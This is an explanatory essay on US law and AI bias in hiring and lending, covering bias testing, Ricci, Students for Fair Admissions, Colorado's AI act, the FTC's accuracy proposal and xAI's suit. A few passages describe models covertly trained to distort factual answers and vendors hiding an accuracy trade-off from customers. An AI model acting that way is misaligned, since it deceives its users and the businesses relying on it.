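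A developer can also test how a model responds to the signs of ethnic background that remain after an employer removes names from résumés. *Beyond the Name* (2026) makes 31 versions of each of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. The versions differ only in a final section of additional information, where the signs of ethnic background range from explicit to subtle. Every version lists the same language skills, because earlier studies found that languages were the main clue to ethnic background in anonymous résumés.

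A test for bias doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* measures bias on a dataset that doesn't record who suited the job, so it assesses accuracy on a different dataset.

The developer should publish results for each group and task, including the poor ones, and list the traits it didn't test. Raman and colleagues don't ask for details of pre-training data, partly because nobody yet knows how to interpret them. Colorado's 2026 act requires a summary of training data, but an employer would probably learn more from a warning that anti-bias instructions stopped working when the prompt included a company description.

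If it were disclosed who uses a model, a regulator could see that the 500 small hotels' tools share one and combine the hotels' figures, which prove nothing separately. Customer lists are commercially sensitive, so Raman and colleagues suggest that some of this information might go to regulators or certification bodies rather than the public. They also warn that strict disclosure rules could burden small companies and strengthen the largest ones.

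Deployers need access to the model for testing, as well as documents. An employer that tests 1,000 applications in four versions, ten times each, has to send 40,000 requests. The developer can keep old model versions available, offer a low price for such tests, and allow them in its terms even where it bans using the model for live decisions. Raman and colleagues also favour legal protection for outside auditors, who may find problems that a company has little incentive to look for.

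In the table, Colorado's duties apply from 1 January 2027, and the last column concerns only the model's developer.

| Measure | Legal duty it would help meet | Does current US law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or rebalance training data | None directly; it may reduce some disparities | No |
| Fine-tune on matched pairs | The ban on disparate treatment | No |
| Preference training with written principles | The ban on disparate treatment | No |
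| Anti-bias instructions | The ban on disparate treatment, if tests show that they work in the actual prompt | No |
| Edit internal representations | The ban on disparate treatment; may reduce disparities that arise through proxies | No |
| Refuse consequential decisions | None directly; it supports the use ban that Colorado's chatbot exclusion requires | No; the exclusion requires only the ban |
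| Evaluate the model for hiring or lending | The deployer's search for a less discriminatory alternative; part of its evidence for business necessity | No; New York City requires audits of some employers' tools |
| Publish the results | Colorado's duty to tell deployers about known limitations and risks | No; Colorado requires disclosure to deployers, not publication |
| Give deployers documentation | Colorado's documentation duty; the deployer's own notices | Yes in Colorado, if the developer markets, configures or contracts for consequential decisions |
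| Give deployers and auditors access for tests | The deployer's duties under Title VII, fair lending law and state law | No |

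## Would training a model to reduce group disparities be unlawful or make it less truthful?

An employer or developer can probably reduce a disparity lawfully by changing the model before anyone applies and then judging every applicant by the same rule. It can't lawfully use a different hiring cut-off for each racial group. Reducing a disparity makes a model less truthful only if it changes an accurate statement or prediction. Disparate impact law mostly concerns choices among people, which aren't true or false in the way that statements and predictions are.

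### Ricci and Students for Fair Admissions

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, and no Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5 to 4.

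The Court held that the city had intentionally discriminated by discarding the results because of the race of the people who did well. Under Title VII, an employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates weren't enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. Because the Court decided the case under Title VII, it didn't rule on whether disparate impact liability is constitutional.

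Under *Ricci*, however, an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race".

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that universities could not count an applicant's race as a plus in admissions. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, but the ruling applied to Harvard, a private university, through Title VI because Harvard takes federal money. A private hotel chain's hiring comes under Title VII instead, so the decision doesn't directly govern it. But judges may well interpret Title VII similarly, and a state law that pushes employers to consider race has to satisfy the Constitution.

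### Four ways to take race into account

The hotel chain could use information about race to measure its results, choose between models, train a model, or set cut-offs. These uses carry very different legal risks.

Measuring is the safest option. If the chain only counts how many Black and white applicants it interviewed, it gives nobody an advantage. An employer that never counts will struggle to discover that its model disfavours anyone, including white applicants. In a lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 act, the Justice Department argued that monitoring leads to adjustment, because a company that sees a gap and faces liability will change its system until the gap disappears. At that point, according to an extract in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This is an objection to the adjustment that follows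 the measurement.

Choosing a model by its impact is harder to defend. In the earlier example, configuration A advanced 200 white and 140 Black applicants, while configuration B advanced 187 and 153 with the same accuracy. Suppose the chain tests both on last year's applications and adopts B because its gap is smaller. A white applicant could argue that the chain picked a rule for its racial results, as New Haven did, and that about 13 white people a year will lose an interview because of it. The chain can reply that nobody's race affects their score under B, and that no current applicant had already earned an interview under A. Title VII also makes an employer liable for refusing such an alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one violated the same statute.

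The chain's position is much weaker if it runs A on this year's applicants, sees the gap, and reruns the applications with B before sending invitations. That is close to what New Haven did, and it is tempting with a language model because rerunning the applications takes minutes. To justify the switch, the chain would need strong evidence that using A was unlawful. A ratio of 0.70 alone wouldn't be enough, though proof that B works equally well would help.

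The third practice is to use group labels in training, and the purpose of the labels matters. Training on matched pairs uses them to teach the model that race should make no difference, and it would be perverse to call that a racial preference. The argument against any use of labels is that the developer sorts people by race and changes the model accordingly, which *Students for Fair Admissions* arguably makes suspect even when the aim is to prevent discrimination.

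Training a model to select equal shares of each group is riskier. Even if the finished model never receives an applicant's race, it can learn to reward signs of it. If training leads the model to stop rewarding "polish", which had nothing to do with running a front desk, the chain has removed a bad criterion. But if the model learns to add points for membership of a Black alumni association, it is using a proxy for race, and a white applicant would have a good discrimination claim. A developer that trains for equal selection rates should check which of these has happened, for example by testing the same résumé with and without such details.

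*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites work by Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie on algorithms that recommend criminal sentences. They explain that race correlates so strongly with other factors that withholding it from an algorithm won't prevent disparities and may even worsen them. Leaving race out of the data can also give a company an excuse, because it can argue that its model could not have discriminated by race without that information.

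The law is clearest on using different cut-offs for different groups. Suppose, as before, that scores average 70 for white applicants and 68 for Black applicants, with a standard deviation of 10. Cut-offs of 86.4 and 84.4 would advance 5% of each group, for an impact ratio of 1.0. But an applicant who scores 85 would get an interview only if they were Black. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or "use different cutoff scores" on the basis of race or sex.

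Title VII does not allow separate cut-offs for different groups, even when a test understates how well one group would do the job. That is the best argument for separate cut-offs, since a single cut-off would then treat equally good people unequally, but the chain can fix the test or lower the cut-off for everyone. A plaintiff could not demand separate treatment as a less discriminatory alternative either. Laufer and colleagues' proof uses a theoretical rule that equalises selection rates by rejecting suitable people from only one group. The rule shows what is mathematically possible, but an employer could not lawfully adopt it.

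### How far does Ricci reach?

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter offers two ways to read *Ricci* narrowly. The first is that an employer may lawfully make race-aware choices while designing and testing a system, but not after using it on people. Several scholars read the case this way because of its passage on test design.

The second reading depends on what people have been led to expect. New Haven had told candidates how it would choose, and they had studied for the exam and taken it. On this view, an employer may also correct a system after launch if the correction applies only to future applicants. If the hotel chain audited its June applicants and found a ratio of 0.65, it could switch to a better prompt for July as long as it let June's results stand.

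The second reading suits language models better. Developers and employers revise models and prompts constantly, so a rule that allowed corrections only before the first use would preserve every fault that nobody noticed in testing. The second reading also explains what was unfair to the firefighters, who had done what the city asked before it changed the rules. Someone who applies in July has no similar complaint about a prompt that the chain stopped using in June.

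A remedy can easily go beyond both readings, as a settlement with Meta shows. In 2022, the federal government sued Meta for discriminating in how it showed housing adverts to Facebook users. Its algorithms disproportionately showed Black users adverts for homes in majority-Black zip codes, and white users adverts for homes in majority-white ones. Meta agreed to add a second system that rebalances an advert's audience to better represent everyone eligible to see it. That system adjusts results for actual users while the advert is running. The remedy can be distinguished from *Ricci* because users don't study to receive housing adverts or expect to see a particular one. But because the case settled, no court had to approve the reasoning, and the present Justice Department would probably object to it.

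The chapter also surveys 75 state and federal bills from January 2022 to September 2024, 44 of which expressly targeted AI bias. About 82% of those 44 called for testing or auditing a system's results. The chapter infers from these bills that people expect the law to correct unequal outcomes whether a machine or a person caused them, and argues that courts should therefore keep disparate impact liability for both.

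This is decent evidence of what legislators wanted in those years, but weak evidence of what the Constitution permits. Many of the bills never became law, and Colorado has since repealed the most ambitious one it passed. The argument from *Ricci*'s words about test design is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether regulating AI is popular.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether an employer may adopt a race-neutral rule partly because of its expected racial effect. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter compares the question to university plans that admit the top tenth of every high school's graduates, which treat all applicants alike but aim to produce a diverse class. In 2024, the Court declined to hear two challenges to race-neutral admissions plans at selective public schools. If it eventually rejects such plans, the legality of choosing configuration B for its smaller gap would also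 be in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel already took that stricter view in a June 2026 opinion.

### The argument that Colorado required discrimination

Even if an employer is legally allowed to reduce a disparity voluntarily, a state might not be allowed to require it. In April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's 2024 act violated equal protection by requiring AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

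The first point applies the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about Title VII to a state. It faces the same difficulty, because companies can often reduce a disparity by dropping a bad criterion instead of favouring anyone. The Colorado act also covered only "unlawful" impact, so it arguably added no new standard of discrimination.

The second point is stronger, because a law that condemns differential treatment but excuses some of it invites suspicion. But the exemption was narrower than the Justice Department's summary suggests. As quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026), it covered a system that "[e]xpands an applicant, customer, or participant pool" to promote diversity or make up for past discrimination. Advertising jobs at more colleges would expand the pool, but ranking Black applicants above better-qualified white ones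 would not. A court might still have struck the exemption down, but the replacement act dropped the definition that contained it.

### The order of December 2025 and the FTC's proposal

The second objection is that laws against disparate impact make models produce false outputs. President Trump raised it in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 11 December 2025. The order accused states of requiring companies "to embed ideological bias within models" and said Colorado's 2024 act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias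 Lacks Conviction*).

The FTC proposed an answer on 1 July 2026 in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, so anyone relying on it should check for a final version.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory, which concerns deception. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems give "output that faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives", so customers expect the systems to pursue their aims. On this theory, a company that secretly steers its system towards something else misleads customers and violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers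 to factual questions, to correct what the company regards as historical injustices.

On this theory, ordinary mistakes do not violate Section 5, but lying about how often a system makes them might. A company can also avoid deception by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The law firm Spencer Fane says the FTC accepts that systems legitimately balance goals such as brevity, clarity and accuracy.

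The FTC says that a company that alters its output to comply with state law may still be deceiving its customers, and that federal law overrides a state law requiring such deception (reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). In announcing the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's act appears to coerce companies into altering output to advance "the state's ideological objectives".

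The FTC makes this criticism of both the original act and its replacement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the FTC sees the new liability provisions as "pressure" on developers to alter their models. The provisions could put that pressure on a developer that sells a hiring or lending product. But the maker of a general chatbot has little reason to change its answers because of them, since the replacement act excuses it from liability for uses it didn't intend.

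Critics object mainly that the FTC assumes reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, says this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition, which may need extra training to work equally well on black and white faces. That training makes the system more accurate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build models and what it means for a model to be accurate.

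### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to stop the 2024 act. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company says that it designed Grok to follow "only evidence and reason" and that Colorado wanted to make it promote the state's views, on racial justice in particular.

xAI argues in its complaint that a developer exercises editorial judgement whenever it selects data, ranks answers in training or writes standing instructions. In its example, a model might name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best basketball player because of the text it learned from, but a developer in Oklahoma City could retrain it to name the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. xAI argues that if the state required a change like that, it would be compelling the developer to speak. The company relies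 on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples against her beliefs.

xAI has a separate objection to the act's disclosure duties. States can often require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell. But as PPC Land reports, xAI argues that a developer can't assess the risk of algorithmic discrimination without taking sides in disputes that divide scholars, so the disclosures would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The company also claims that the act was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated equal protection.

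The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, its first litigation against a state AI law under this administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department argued only that the act violated equal protection. Three days later, with all parties' agreement, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the act or investigating violations of it. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes the 2026 act. It lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI must request within 28 days of the state's final rules.

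The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no such request by 16 November. Colorado's new act may therefore take effect on 1 January 2027 while the attorney general still can't enforce it. The order protects companies from penalties for violations during the pause, but it doesn't stop applicants from suing under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

No judge has ruled on any of xAI's constitutional arguments against Colorado. xAI will have to rewrite its case, because the replacement act drops the provisions it mainly challenged, including the duty of care. The disclosures the act still requires, such as intended uses and known limitations, look more like ordinary product information. In March 2026, a federal court refused xAI a preliminary injunction against a California law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit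 Challenging Colorado AI Act*). That ruling doesn't bind the court in Colorado.

### Three outputs, and whether they can be false

Whether reducing a disparity makes a model less truthful depends on whether the model is giving a factual answer, a prediction or a recommendation.

Suppose a user asks what share of white and Black men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960. The census figures in *Griggs* were 34% and 12%. A model that reported a smaller gap would give a false answer, and if its developer had secretly trained it to do so, the FTC's description would fit exactly.

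This can happen by accident, as with the model that gave a wrong answer about women's share of an occupation after Wang, Phan and colleagues told it to be fair. xAI's complaint cites a widely reported case from 2024 in which Google's Gemini drew people of various ethnicities when asked for pictures of German soldiers from the 1940s. So a developer that trains clumsily for equality can make its model less truthful. But disparate impact law doesn't require this, because giving a statistic doesn't select anyone and so there is no selection rate to equalise. If the model had exaggerated the difference by giving 60% and 5%, correcting those figures would reduce a disparity and make the answer true.

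Changing predictions about individuals to reduce a group disparity can make them more or less accurate. Suppose the finance company's model gives each of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants a 20% chance of default, and all of them get loans. If 200 of the white borrowers and 150 of the Black borrowers default, the model overstated the risk for the Black group, and lowering that group's figure to 15% would correct the error. If 200 in each group default, the 20% figure was accurate for both, and lowering it for the Black group would introduce an error.

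Even in the first case, the company can't just subtract five points from every Black applicant's figure, because that would make race an input. It could instead add rent payment records, which might explain why those applicants were safer than they looked. The correction would then be more accurate and would follow the same rule for every applicant.

Sometimes there is no single correct estimate of a person's risk. One model might compare a loan applicant with people who have similar incomes, 10% of whom default. Another might compare her with people who have similar rent histories, 25% of whom default. Both can be right on average about the people they describe, so a lender that picks the model with the smaller gap between demographic groups hasn't replaced a true prediction about her with a false one. Someone also has to decide what the model should predict. If a hotel chain wants to predict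 who will be a good manager, it has to decide whether avoiding billing errors matters more than calming guests, and data can't determine which it should value more.

Discrimination law also forbids people to act on some true predictions. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required larger pension contributions from women than from men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but held the practice unlawful under Title VII. A model can accurately report the difference in life expectancy even though the employer may not charge women more because of it.

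The third output, "interview this applicant", is advice about what to do. It may rest on claims that are true or false, such as that she spent four years at a front desk, and the model should get those right whatever the law requires. Configurations A and B each advanced 340 people, of whom 240 were suitable, so having 13 more Black applicants doesn't make B's list less truthful than A's.

The FTC has a point about configuration C, which advances only 230 suitable people and so does its job slightly worse in exchange for a smaller gap. If the chain asks for C, the model does what its customer asked and nobody is deceived. If a vendor makes that trade without telling the chain, while advertising the most accurate screening available, the chain has paid for something it didn't get. A hidden preference for one group would be worse, because it could also expose the chain to a disparate treatment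 suit. The sensible remedy in both cases is to tell the customer, and Colorado's act doesn't prevent that.

### Is a hiring score protected speech?

xAI's argument is strongest for chatbot answers on history or politics, which resemble an encyclopedia or a newspaper column. It is weakest for a résumé score. When the Supreme Court held in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) that law schools had to admit military recruiters, it observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. That doesn't turn the ban into a regulation of speech. An employer that uses Grok to reject people is likewise hiring, whatever form the rejection takes.

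xAI's best reply is that Grok's hiring scores and historical answers come from the same model, so retraining it on different data to satisfy an employment law might change its answers to a student's questions about the Civil War. That is a fair concern about retraining, but a developer can instead write instructions for a hiring product, or switch on an internal edit only when the model screens applicants, without changing its other answers. A law that could be satisfied only by retraining the whole model would raise a harder question than any current law does.

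The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a language model's output is its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which xAI also cites, the Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show as expression when the company was enforcing its own standards. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A model that scores résumés against an employer's criteria may be closer to those feeds.

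It is equally uncertain whether the FTC's theory could displace Colorado's act. A policy statement isn't binding law, so a court would have to find the conflict in the FTC Act itself. Arnold & Porter point out that a company can arguably comply with a state discrimination law and tell its users the truth about it, in which case the two laws don't conflict. The FTC could answer that such state laws still obstruct its work because they pressure developers to make changes that are hard to describe fully.

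The FTC's proposal faces much the same speech objection as Colorado's act. If choosing what a model should say is editorial judgement, a federal agency that punishes "ideological" choices is interfering with it too. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that shares the FTC's worries about state laws, also urged the agency to use Section 5 with restraint. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing false advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That defence works if a vendor lies about its model's accuracy, but much less well if a developer's only offence is an answer the commissioners consider slanted.

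Until courts rule, Arnold & Porter advises developers to be able to show that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate, disclosed reasons. A dated record of those reasons would also help under *Ricci*, since it could prove that the developer or employer chose a configuration before knowing which applicants would gain or lose.
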